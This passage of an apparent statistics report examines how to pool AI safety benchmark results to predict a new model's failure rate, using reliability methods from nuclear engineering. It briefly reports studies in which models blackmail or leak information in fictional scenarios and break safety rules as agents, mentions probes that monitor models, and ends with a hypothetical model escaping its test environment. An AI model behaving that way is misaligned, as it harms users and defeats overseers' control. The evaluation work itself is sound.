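The clearest test of whether a hierarchy improves predictions comes from software agents. *HSPR* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) predicts an agent's score on four versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems, after running the agent on only a tenth of the tasks. It groups tasks that had the same pattern of successes and failures across earlier agents. The new agent's success rate in each group has a beta distribution around the rate implied by its estimated ability. The version without this hierarchy removes the groups' extra uncertainty. The table gives the mean error in percentage points.

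| SWE-bench version | Agents | With hierarchy | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 35 | 1.93 | 1.90 |
| Verified | 70 | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| Full | 14 | 0.72 | 1.33 |
| Pro | 14 | 2.10 | 2.03 |
| Average | | 1.66 | 1.81 |

Removing the hierarchy raised the average error by 0.14 points, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.30. Nearly all of the difference comes from the Full version, where groups average about eight tasks. Groups in Verified average only 1.2 tasks, so there is almost nothing to pool.

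This comparison tests pooling over tasks, because both versions use earlier agents' records and a prior for the new agent's ability. In the same paper, a plain average over randomly chosen tasks had a mean error of 4.5 points. Applying the full statistical model to randomly chosen tasks reduced this to 3.1, as did a simpler method that drew tasks from each level of difficulty. Earlier agents therefore seem to help largely by showing which tasks are hard. Choosing tasks adaptively reduced the error to 1.7. Some of the earlier agents may share an underlying AI model with the agent under test, which would make prediction easier than for a truly new agent.

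### Items or AI models as the population

Most of this work treats test items as the sample and each AI model as fixed. The rest also treats AI models as draws from a population, as Kaplan did with nuclear plants.

| Work | Population | Prior for an untested AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Miller | Questions | No |
| Longjohn and colleagues | Tasks, separately for each AI model | No |
| Llewellyn and colleagues | Groups of similar prompts | No |
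| Luettgau and colleagues | Domains, tasks and AI models | In principle, from two to four models |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | AI models | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | Groups of tasks, and agents | Yes |

A population of questions can be used to estimate how an AI model would do on other questions, but not how another AI model would do on any of them. In nuclear terms, each question is a demand on one pump, and more demands on that pump cannot show how much pumps differ.

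Suppose evaluators have run so many prompts that they know several AI models' failure rates exactly. The rates centre on 1.7%, and their log-odds have a sample standard deviation of 0.79, as they would for two models that fail on 1% and 3% of prompts. The table gives the 95% range for the next model's failure rate. It assumes that log-odds are normally distributed across models, with a hyperprior flat in the population mean and proportional to 1/σ, where σ is the population standard deviation.

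| AI models tested | Range for the next model's failure rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | almost 0 to 99.97% |
| 4 | 0.1% to 23% |
| 20 | 0.3% to 9% |

As with a small fleet of plants, longer records cannot narrow these ranges. The half-normal hyperprior for σ from HiBayES's second use case is stronger and would narrow the range based on two models to about 0.9–3.3%, but almost all of that precision would come from the hyperprior. Luettgau and colleagues do not use their method this way, and they list predicting an untested AI model from another in the same family as future work.

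Item-response models usually start with many more AI models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues give ability a standard normal prior, which is the population distribution and also sets the scale for the item difficulties. The same prior applies to an untested AI model. For a prompt with a = 1 and b = −1, which a model of average ability fails 27% of the time, it gives a 95% range of 5% to 72% for the new model's chance of failing. The range is wide because AI models differ widely in how they handle harmful requests. It also depends on the assumption that the new model is exchangeable with the 192 already tested, 36 of which belong to one family, Alibaba's Qwen.

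## Whether AI models and developers are exchangeable units

Whether a new AI model is exchangeable with earlier ones depends on what the evaluator knows about them. An evaluator who follows the field expects a leading company's newest model to refuse more harmful requests than a small, freely downloadable model from two years ago, so swapping the two models' names would change the probabilities the evaluator assigns to their failure rates. Models that share a short description (developer, size, release date, safeguards) can still be exchangeable with each other if the description captures what the evaluator knows, because swapping them would then leave those probabilities unchanged.

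### The case for pooling and the case against

Most large language models share a basic architecture, learn from overlapping collections of text and are then trained in similar ways to be helpful and cautious. Evaluators can also give them all the same prompts. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and concluded that newer ones may be converging in their outputs even when they differ on the surface.

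Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, found a similar trend in models' estimates of AI risk. The standard deviation of the estimates was 5.5 percentage points among models released before March 5, 2026, and 3.4 among later ones. However, these estimates are stated opinions, not failure data, and Kauk suggests that newer models' estimates may be closer together because the models share more training data, including published estimates.

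The case against pooling rests on how developers make and sell models. A new version usually inherits data and methods from its predecessor, so the two are not independent draws. Developers also copy from each other, sometimes without saying so. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though they knew of no publicly stated link between the two. Fixes for known failures, by contrast, make a new version differ from its predecessor. Companies also use different safeguards. One may block a request before it reaches the model, while another relies on the model to refuse.

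Evaluators can avoid deciding whether AI models are exchangeable by giving each model a separate effect, as *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) recommends. This is a sensible way to rank six models, but like Miller's method, it provides no prior for a seventh.

### Seven AI models on a child-safety test

*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI models on 500 prompts from 12 areas of child safety. Some prompts read like messages from a lonely teenager who has grown attached to a chatbot, others like requests from an adult who wants to deceive a child. Each model answered every prompt three times. A panel of three AI models scored the answers, and a weighted average of the scores determined which answers counted as failures.

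| AI model | Developer | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 7.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 21.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 31.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | xAI | 33.1% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | 33.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 58.0% |

With 500 prompts per model, sampling error accounts for only about 1% of the variance between these rates on the log-odds scale. The grading is a bigger worry, because Claude Opus 4.6 has 70% of the weight in the panel's score and the two models from its developer, Anthropic, have the lowest failure rates. The panel agreed with parents' judgments about as well as parents agreed with each other, so the ranking is probably sound. But if Claude graded Anthropic's models leniently, the result would look just like a real difference between developers.

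To predict an eighth model's rate, use the same normal population and hyperprior as in the earlier example with two, four and 20 models. The seven log-odds have a mean of −1.35, which corresponds to a failure rate of 21%, and a standard deviation of 1.37. The range for the eighth model's log-odds is

−1.35 ± t × 1.37 × √(1 + 1/7)

where t comes from a Student-t distribution with six degrees of freedom and is 2.45 for a 95% range.

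| Probability | Range for the eighth model's failure rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 8% to 43% |
| 80% | 3% to 68% |
| 95% | 0.7% to 90% |

The 95% range covers almost every possible rate. Treating the fitted mean and standard deviation as known narrows it to 1.7% to 79%, and a beta population with the same mean and variance as the seven rates gives 1.6% to 70%. Even with these narrower ranges, the eighth model could be the best or the worst of the group.

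The seven models provide very little prior information about an eighth. The beta population is equivalent to 4.6 prompts, and the formula that Neuenschwander and colleagues derived for clinical trials puts the limit at about three. If the eighth model passes 50 prompts without a failure, its estimated failure rate is 2.3% with the prior from the other seven and 1.9% with a flat prior that ignores them.

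### A test on which models differ less

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 AI models from six developers on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant or replying to a clinic. Each model ran in up to five harnesses, the software through which a model reads files and takes action. In 15.7% of the 53,100 runs, the model broke at least one safety rule, for example by revealing a private calendar entry.

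Among the 11 models that ran in every harness, the choice of model explained 75.5% of the variation in safety failures between combinations of model and harness, and the choice of harness explained 4.7%. This is a good reason to treat the AI model as the unit and combine its runs from different harnesses. Models can differ little in absolute terms even when they account for most of the variation, and the total variation here is small, so the 75.5% figure is not a reason against pooling across models.

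| | CAREBench | ShellBench |
|---|---|---|
| AI models | 7 | 12 |
| Lowest and highest failure rate | 2.3% and 58.0% | 9.4% and 24.4% |
| Standard deviation of log-odds | 1.37 | 0.34 |
| 95% range for the next model | 0.7% to 90% | 8% to 28% |
| Worth of the prior, in independent responses | 3 to 5 | about 65 |

The two tests probably differ because they measure different things. Many CAREBench prompts ask for something a developer could deliberately allow or forbid, such as romantic role-play, and developers have chosen differently. In ShellBench, many failures are oversights. One task required the model to keep a child's school pickup covered, and any submission that didn't mention the pickup failed. In total, 79.5% of submissions to that task failed. When a few hard requirements cause many of the failures, models tend to have similar failure rates.

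ShellBench's failure counts are also rough. Human reviewers checked 17 cases in which the AI judge had found a broken safety rule and agreed with it in only 10. Some runs counted as safety failures because they left no files. Meta's Muse Wonder Full failed in 26.0% of its runs in one harness and 10.3% in another, mostly for this reason.

*SecDrift* (2026), a study of security flaws in AI-written code, reports a standard deviation between models of about 1.2 in log-odds within a single coding scenario, which is similar to the CAREBench figure. The scenarios themselves vary much more, with a standard deviation of 5.5, and most are so easy or so hard that the choice of model makes no difference. Averaged over scenarios, the standard deviation between models shrinks to roughly 0.35, close to the ShellBench figure. A standard deviation taken from one published analysis can therefore be badly wrong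 as a prior for another, even when both use log-odds.

### Rankings that change with the test

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six AI models from six developers on four benchmarks that cover social bias, common falsehoods, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that break up a question or have the model check its own answer. Across 60,112 scored responses, the benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation and the scaffold explained 0.5%.

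Some benchmarks are harder for every model, so the 15.1% doesn't by itself mean that models rank differently on different benchmarks. Gringras's other results are better evidence of this. On the same sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 did best when the questions were multiple-choice and Claude Opus 4.6 did best when they were open-ended. A scaffold that splits a question into parts lowered Opus's score on these questions by 16.8 points and raised the score of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8 points.

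Gringras also estimated how reliably a combined score from the four benchmarks separates the models, on a scale from 0 to 1. The result was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88, so six models are too few to show whether a general level of safety exists. Gringras concludes that evaluators need to test each configuration separately. An evaluator who pools data should therefore fit a new population for each test.

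Close scores on a single test can also hide differences between models. In CAREBench, Gemini, Grok and Kimi had failure rates within two points of each other, but Grok's failures were much more serious than Gemini's, averaging 3.96 against 2.76 on a five-point scale. Models can also seem alike when a test samples too few answers per prompt. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, found that four models looked similar with up to three answers per prompt but had substantially different failure probabilities with 20 to 100.

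*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict ShellBench. The study gave 34 AI models from seven families 200 radiology questions under six conditions. The condition explained 45% of the variation in high-risk errors and the model family only 8%. One condition supplied an explanation that supported the correct answer, which cut high-risk errors from 12.0% to 2.6%. No ShellBench harness gave that kind of help, so the two percentages reflect the range of conditions more than the models.

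Family explains 8% of the total variation, which is weak evidence that families matter at all. Sorting 34 models into seven random groups would explain, on average, 6/33 (18%) of the differences between models. Those differences make up at most 55% of the total variation, so random groups could explain up to 10% of the total on average.

### Mistakes that models share

Several researchers have asked whether models from different developers fail on the same questions. Kim and colleagues compared pairs of models on two leaderboards, counting only questions that both models got wrong. On the leaderboard with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On the one with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

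Knowing who developed the models helps only a little in predicting which pairs agree. The table gives the increase in agreement, in percentage points, estimated in Kim and colleagues' regressions.

| | 71 models | 349 models |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| Same base architecture | not available | 7.6 |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | 13.5 | 5.0 |

Later studies agree that errors overlap heavily but not that they overlap more within a family:

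- *Hidden Clones* (2026) covers 17 models that answer questions about images. Their errors had a correlation of 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them.
- *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) reports the reverse, 0.48 within families and 0.60 between them. The difference could be due to chance once the analysis allows for how capable the models are.
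- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. Human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.
- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

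CAREBench has the same pattern. If the seven models had failed independently on each prompt, the expected number of prompts that all seven failed would be 0.004. The actual number was three. One of these prompts was a message from a user grieving over how an update had changed a chatbot's personality.

None of this shows that the models have similar failure rates. Correlated errors concern which prompts models fail on, whereas a population distribution describes how often they fail. A model with a 2% failure rate could fail only on prompts that a model with a 58% rate also fails on. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates the two effects for models that estimate rough quantities. Errors had a correlation of 0.59 between different models and 0.91 between two answers from the same model. After the researchers subtracted the model's average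 error on each question within a run, the correlation between two answers from one model fell to near zero, so the overlap came from the questions.

Because models share errors, the choice of prompts affects all the failure rates being pooled. ShellBench has 100 tasks. If every model failed on exactly the same ones, the average failure rate of 15.7% would have a standard error of 3.6 percentage points as an estimate for other everyday tasks, and testing more models would not reduce it. The actual standard error is lower because the models' failures only partly overlap. A mistake in a shared grader's instructions also changes all the rates at once.

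Models can be correlated and still be exchangeable, but problems arise when the analyst treats all pairs of models alike even though some pairs are more closely related than others.

### Adding a developer level

An analyst who expects models from one developer to resemble each other can give each developer its own average. Kauk wrote out this structure for 241 models from 33 developers. Applied to failure rates and without Kauk's other predictors, it is

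logit(p) = μ + u + v, with u ~ Normal(0, σ_u²) and v ~ Normal(0, σ_v²)

Here u is the developer's deviation from the overall mean, shared by all its models, and v is the single model's deviation from its developer's average. Two models from one developer then have a correlation of

ρ = σ_u² / (σ_u² + σ_v²)

and models from different developers have none, given μ. With n models divided equally among developers, m from each, the variance of the average log-odds is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for unrelated models. The effective number of units is therefore

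n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Take 12 models from four developers with a within-developer correlation of 0.6. They count as 12/(1 + 2 × 0.6), or about 5.5.

| Within-developer correlation | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of units | 12 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 4.3 | 4 |

More models from the same four developers would add little information. At a correlation of 0.6, the effective number of models never exceeds 4/0.6, or 6.7, even with a hundred models from each developer. Treating the original 12 models as independent makes the standard error for the population mean a third too small.

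The correlation is hard to estimate. In CAREBench, only Anthropic and OpenAI have two models each. An analysis of variance of the log-odds gives a correlation of about 0.5, but the 95% interval runs from below zero to 0.95. ShellBench has four developers with two or three models each, and the same calculation on its failure rates gives a correlation of about zero, with an upper limit of 0.73. Its 12 models could therefore count as anywhere from about six to 12 independent models.

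Model size may explain the ShellBench result. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra broke a safety rule in 9.4% of runs and its much cheaper GPT-6 Luna did so in 20.6%, so one company's models span almost the whole range of results on the test. Comparing each developer's best model, or adjusting for size, might show more resemblance.

Including the developer level changes the predictions for CAREBench. The next table uses the estimated variances, about 1.0 for developers and 1.0 for models within a developer. It treats them as known, so its ranges are too narrow.

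| Next model comes from | Median failure rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7% | 0.8% to 44% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 5% to 82% |
| A developer with no tested models | 23% | 1.4% to 85% |

Knowing that the next model is Anthropic's lowers its median failure rate to a third of the figure for an unknown developer, but the upper end of the range is still 44%. OpenAI's range is wide because the failure rate fell from 58.0% with GPT-5.4 to 21.7% with GPT-5.5, the only two of its models tested. A prior based on GPT-5.4 would have greatly overestimated GPT-5.5's failure rate.

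Successive models can also fail on different kinds of prompts. Claude Opus 4.6 did well on emotional prompts and failed mostly on technical requests with a respectable cover story, such as software to guess the age of people in photographs. Claude Fable 5 had almost no failures in several categories of deliberate misuse, and most of its remaining failures were on emotional and mental-health prompts.

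### Known differences and dependence

Known differences between AI models can be large. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) gave 72 AI models 270 harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot, such as ignoring an emergency alarm. The median proprietary model complied or otherwise broke medical ethics in 23.7% of cases, compared with 72.8% for the median model with downloadable weights. Among the downloadable models, size and release date mattered most.

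Pooling all 72 models would pull the private models' estimates up and the others' down. Letting the average rate depend on the known features can correct this, as with the motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps, if enough models share each feature.

Adding predictors does not solve the separate problem of dependence between units. Nakao and Takemoto's 72 models include 14 that other groups had adapted for medicine from general models such as Llama 3. An adapted model inherits much of its behavior from the original, and the medical training brought no significant overall gain in safety. Even if a regression gets the average effect of size and date right, an adapted model and its original tend to fall on the same side of the prediction. They provide less evidence than two unrelated models, so an analyst who ignores the link will be too sure of the result.

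A nested structure can account for this only when the analyst knows how the models are related, so it misses copying that developers keep secret, as may have happened with the Google and Writer models. *Hidden Clones* partly addresses this problem by grouping models by their errors alone, which produced groups that largely matched the known families. But models can also make similar errors because they share data or because the questions are hard, so this method can suggest a link but not prove one.

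Fixes make failure data dependent over time, as redesigns after accidents do for reactors. Using release date as a predictor accounts for the average improvement but not for which failures developers chose to fix. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues withheld part of their prompt collection to check whether future models improve only on the published prompts.

A change that affects every model at once is even harder to predict. Suppose someone discovers an attack that gets past the safeguards of all 12 models in a data set. The earlier records may accurately show how much the models differed before the attack, but they contain no information about how far all the rates will rise. All 12 records come from the same period, so they effectively count as one unit for that question.

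### Incidents in real use

All these failure rates come from tests. The direct counterpart of Kaplan's data would be a count of real incidents for each developer, divided by how much people used its models. No one seems to have published a hierarchical analysis of such data, although several groups have worked on parts of the problem.

The closest work is *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for AI insurance that compares an index of incidents with an index of usage. Usage is growing substantially faster than incidents, which suggests that incidents per unit of usage are falling. But the incident index mixes real harms with blocked attempts at misuse and unproven legal claims, and the paper calls it very noisy. The usage index combines numbers of users, volumes of text and spending. The comparison covers trends in the totals, so it doesn't estimate how much developers differ.

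Measuring exposure is the main obstacle. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) defines exposure as the opportunity for harm to occur and notes that analysts usually have to piece it together from partial sources. Sometimes the evidence is too weak to estimate exposure even to the nearest factor of ten. The measures in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) vary in quality, from the miles that self-driving car companies report to California's motor vehicle department to the number of people who have bookmarked the main deepfake software projects on GitHub.

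*Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) fits a population distribution of failure rates to about a hundred disk drive models with known exposure, using manufacturer, capacity and year of introduction as predictors. Partial pooling forecast later years far better than a single common rate did. Even after allowing for those predictors, the standard deviation of the drive models' failure rates is 87% of the mean, compared with 70% for the raw CAREBench rates. Pooling still works better for drives, largely because there are so many models with years of recorded use.

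For AI models, errors in exposure could easily hide the differences an analyst wants to measure. Suppose outsiders can estimate each developer's usage only to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence. That uncertainty alone adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.56 to the logarithm of every incident rate, which is more than the spread between models in ShellBench.

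## Predicting a new AI model's failure rate from its known features

An evaluator usually knows a new AI model's developer, release date and capability scores before counting its failures. A population distribution that ignores these features gives every new model the same prior, which on CAREBench allowed almost any failure rate. Regression lets the population mean depend on the features, so the distribution around that mean covers only the variation that the features don't explain.

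### Regression on features

For equipment with a gamma population, the analyst can write the expected failure rate of plant i as

μᵢ = exp(b₀ + b₁xᵢ)

where xᵢ is a feature, such as the type of motor that drives the pump. The plant's true rate then comes from Gamma(α, α/μᵢ), which has mean μᵢ, and the usual update gives

(α + kᵢ)/(α/μᵢ + Tᵢ)

Each estimate now moves towards the mean for plants with the same features. If the regression mean for motor-driven pumps is 0.037 and α is 2, plant A's estimate after four years without a failure is 2/(54 + 4), or 0.034. Pooling all five invented plants gave 0.086. The analyst has to assume exchangeability only for the ratios λᵢ/μᵢ of each plant's failure rate to the mean predicted from its features.

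Gaver, Jacobs and O'Muircheartaigh (1990), in *Regression analysis of hierarchical poisson-like event rate data*, used simulations to compare two population distributions for predicting future failures with such a regression, a gamma and the heavier-tailed log-Student-t. Their results tentatively suggest that a gamma model adapts well enough to data from a log-Student-t population, especially if the extra computing is a burden. An analyst today can fit both, since computing is no longer much of a burden.

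Engineers face a similar problem when a new product is an updated version of an old one. *An Investigation of Estimation Performance for a Multivariate Poisson-Gamma Model* (Schwarzenegger, 2023), a doctoral thesis at the University of Strathclyde, describes earlier work by Lesley Walls and John Quigley in which a development team combined records from previous design versions with new test data. Schwarzenegger's own model assumes that related items have correlated, gamma-distributed failure rates. In simulations, using the right correlation significantly reduced the estimation error, but the estimates could be misleading if the correlation was wrong.

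An old version's failure rate helps much in predicting a new version's only if the two are highly correlated. If the log failure rates of successive versions follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, knowing the old rate exactly still leaves a fraction 1 − ρ² of the variance in the new log rate. At a correlation of 0.5, three-quarters of the variance remains, and the prediction interval for the log rate shrinks by only 13%.

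For AI models, a regression with several features might be

log λᵢ = b₀ + b₁cᵢ + b₂tᵢ + b₃sᵢ + u + vᵢ

Here c is a capability score (perhaps an item-response ability), t is the release date, and s is 1 if the model has a particular safeguard and 0 if not. The developer effect u and the model's own deviation v are as before. When failure rates are not small, the log-odds should replace the logarithm.

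Researchers were predicting AI models' performance from their features before they applied the idea to safety. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the original scaling laws of 2020 related a model's scale to its error in predicting unseen text. Later "observational" scaling laws summarized many benchmark scores as a few capabilities and let the relationship between scale and capability differ by model family. They predicted benchmark scores better than laws based on computing power or model size alone. This supports using measured capability as a predictor and allowing for differences between developers, but features that predict benchmark scores may not predict safety failures.

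### Eight models and a ninth

Suppose an evaluator fits a straight line to the log failure rates of n models, with one predictor x and a residual spread of s around the line. The standard deviation for a new model at x* is

s √[1 + 1/n + (x* − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²]

The 1 accounts for the new model's own deviation from the line, the 1/n for uncertainty about the line's height, and the last term for uncertainty about its slope. The last term grows with the square of the new model's distance from the average of the models already tested.

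Take eight models with capability scores from 1 to 8 and a residual spread of 0.8 on the natural-log scale. Their average score is 4.5 and the sum of squares is 42. For a ninth model at capability 10, the standard deviation is

0.8 × √(1 + 0.125 + 30.25/42) = 1.09

A 90% interval extends 1.94 standard deviations either way (from a Student-t distribution with six degrees of freedom), which is 2.11 on the log scale, or a factor of about 8. If the line predicts a failure rate of 1%, the interval runs from 0.12% to 8%.

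The next table compares this straight line with a curve that adds an x² term, assuming both have the same residual spread. Each entry is the factor by which the 90% interval extends above and below the prediction.

| Capability of the new model | 4.5 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 5.2 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 11 |
| Curve | 6.2 | 8.2 | 45 | 920 |

Allowing for a bend in the line makes little difference within the range of the tested models, but at capability 10 it widens the interval from a factor of 8 to a factor of 45. Most of the apparent precision there comes from assuming that the line is straight. Testing more models would help only up to a point, because even if the evaluator knew the line exactly, the new model's own deviation would leave a factor of 3.7 either way.

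Data from eight models also provide little evidence about whether failures rise or fall with capability. The 95% interval for the slope extends 0.30 on either side of the estimate, so it would exclude zero only if the fitted failure rate changed at least about eightfold between the weakest and strongest models.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, makes a similar calculation for the effort needed to correct a failure in models of different sizes. With five sizes covering a hundredfold range, estimating the slope to within 0.1 requires a residual spread of no more than 0.11. For failure rates, sampling error alone would exceed 0.11 unless each model had failed about 80 times.

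### Does capability predict safety failures?

Studies from 2025 and 2026 disagree on whether more capable models fail more or less often. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) found that attacks succeeded less often against more capable models, although four early Llama models were more resistant than their capability scores predicted. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms* (2025) found that agents that did better work were more likely to carry out harmful actions. In *PropensityBench* (2025), the correlation between general capability and safety was only about 0.10.

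Part of the disagreement comes from how the tests define a failure. AgentHarm, a test of harmful tasks for agents, scores how much of the task an agent completes, so an incompetent attempt counts as safe and capable models look worse. Capable models can look better when safe behaviour requires skill. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) fitted regressions on size for 18 open models. As size increased, their safety rate improved 0.45 times as fast as their ability to produce a workable plan. A separate measure of intent to plan safely stayed between 38% and 57% at every size, and the study attributes the safety gains mainly to better planning.

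Comparing models within a family removes some differences between developers, but the results are still mixed. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) found that moving from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8 raised the capability score by 0.71 and lowered the safety score by 0.09. Two similar moves within Google's Gemini family added about 0.6 to capability and raised safety by 0.11 and 0.05. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared smaller and larger models in two families, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen3.6, and found that misalignment rose with size in one family and fell in the other. A regression with one capability slope for all developers would therefore be wrong for at least one of those two families.

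### Forecasts checked on later models

Most of these studies describe the models they tested. It is more informative to predict the results of models left out of the fit, then check the predictions. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) came close to doing this. It first tested 21 models in fictional scenarios where an agent could blackmail someone or leak information. More capable models tended to behave less safely (rank correlation −0.44).

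Wang and colleagues then added models in two batches. The first six showed the opposite trend. Before testing the second batch, they predicted that the correlation across all models would lie between −0.20 and +0.25 and that its interval would exclude −0.44. The correlation across all 40 models was −0.16, inside the predicted range, but its interval still included −0.44. Among the 19 new models alone, the correlation was +0.07, so an evaluator who extrapolated the original trend would have expected a pattern that did not appear.

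In the same study, models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, correlated even more strongly with their ability to recognize harmless agent records as harmless, at 0.85 across the first nine models. With 20 models, the correlation fell to 0.16. After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues still found sizeable differences between developers. Among models from the same developer, the relationship between capability and safety was positive for some developers and negative for others.

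Prediction works much better in a more controlled setting. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Anthropic, 2026) studied small classifiers, called probes, that monitor a model by reading its internal activity. The researchers trained probes on 20 base models from five families. Laws fitted to the smallest models in a family predicted the probe's error on the next larger model to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. But these laws predicted a monitor's error rather than the model's own failure rate, and the models had not yet gone through safety training. Developers also change far more than size between one released model and the next.

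The most direct test on released models comes from OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and used an AI grader to count instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the rates in real use, though they had improved the method after the model's release.

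Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on the log scale across three models. A high correlation is easy to get because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. In the eight categories compared below, the previous model's rates alone have a correlation of 0.92 with GPT-5.4's. In the preregistered test, the simulation did not beat a forecast that every rate would stay the same as GPT-5.2's overall, but it did in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by at least half.

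Williams and colleagues also fitted a linear regression for each of nine kinds of disallowed content, relating the log failure rate on a set of difficult prompts to the log failure rate in real use across GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The simulation outperformed the regression for six of the nine kinds.

A line fitted through three models can slope the wrong way. In the published rates for sexual content, the models that failed more often on the difficult prompts happened to fail less often in real use. GPT-5.4 failed on 6.7% of the difficult prompts, up from 3.9% for GPT-5.2. A line refitted to the rounded figures therefore predicts that the failure rate in use will fall from 89 to about 54 per 100,000 replies, but it rose to 110.

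The same data allow a simple test of extrapolation over time. The table covers eight of the nine categories, leaving out extremism because GPT-5's rate was close to zero. The trend line is fitted to each category's earlier log rates, with the models equally spaced in order of release. Each entry is the geometric mean, across categories, of the factor by which the forecast missed the actual rate.

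| Forecast | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Same rate as the previous model | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Trend line through earlier models | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Simulation | 2.2 | 1.3 |

Extrapolating a trend line worked very well for GPT-5.4, but it was the worst of the three methods for GPT-5.2, when there were only two earlier models to fit. Hateful content had risen from 11 incidents per 100,000 replies in GPT-5 to 38 in GPT-5.1, so the line predicted 127 for GPT-5.2, whereas the actual rate was 18. The GPT-5.4 prediction had the advantage of a third model to fit, but a single success on eight related categories is still weak evidence for the method.

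Any such forecast also has limited precision because a model's failure rate can change over time. Williams and colleagues found that in a typical category the misbehaviour rate varied more during one model's time in use than between successive models. Changes in system prompts and in what people ask may explain some of this. A regression that treats each model's failure rate as fixed omits this variation.

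### Capability, date and safeguards

Newer models tend to be more capable and to have more safeguards, so the effects of release date, capability and safeguards are hard to separate in a regression. If capability and release date have a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of each slope is 3.2 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated (1/√(1 − 0.95²)). This has little effect on predictions while the features stay correlated in the same way, but it can make predictions much worse if that changes.

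Suppose each unit of capability raises the log failure rate by 0.3, but developers add safeguards with each unit that lower the log rate by 0.5. A regression on capability alone would have a slope of −0.2, so it would predict lower failure rates for stronger models. If the next model gains two units of capability but has the same safeguards as the last one, its failure rate will be e^(2 × 0.5) ≈ 2.7 times the predicted rate.

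An evaluator can measure a safeguard's effect directly by testing the same model with and without it. No such test exists for release date, which is a proxy for everything that changed between releases, including new attacks.

A regression that adds up a separate effect for each feature can also miss the effects of combinations. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tried to predict which kinds of misalignment would emerge after training different models on different data. The choice of dataset accounted for 33% of the variation, the model for 19% and the kind of failure for 8%. The remaining 40% was interaction, meaning that it depended on the particular combination of these factors. Noise in the labels inflates the 40%, but an additive regression could not have predicted any of it.

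### Failures that appear late

A falling failure rate can hide a kind of failure that is becoming more common. Suppose the eight models fail in two ways. The first affects 10% of prompts at capability 1 and halves with each further unit, while the second affects 0.005% at capability 1 and grows by 60% with each unit. The total failure rate falls at every step, from 10% to 0.21%, and a straight line fitted to the log rates predicts 0.045% at capability 10. The true rate there is 0.36%, eight times as high, because nearly all failures are by then of the second kind.

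This error is systematic. Canale proves that a single power law fitted to smaller models always under-predicts the total for larger ones when that total is a sum of power laws with different exponents. The proof does not cover failures that level off or disappear with scale, for which the fit can over-predict instead. Fitting each kind of failure separately avoids the problem if the evaluator knows the kinds and has seen enough failures of each.

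Some failures cannot occur below a certain level of ability. A model that cannot find a flaw in its test environment will never escape from it, however badly it behaves otherwise. If eight models each pass 1,000 such tests, the pooled record puts the failure rate below about 0.04%, with 95% confidence. That limit does not apply to a ninth model that has just become able to find the flaw. As with the explosive valves that could not leak, the useful knowledge is about how the failure happens, so the evaluator should test for the ability as well as count failures.

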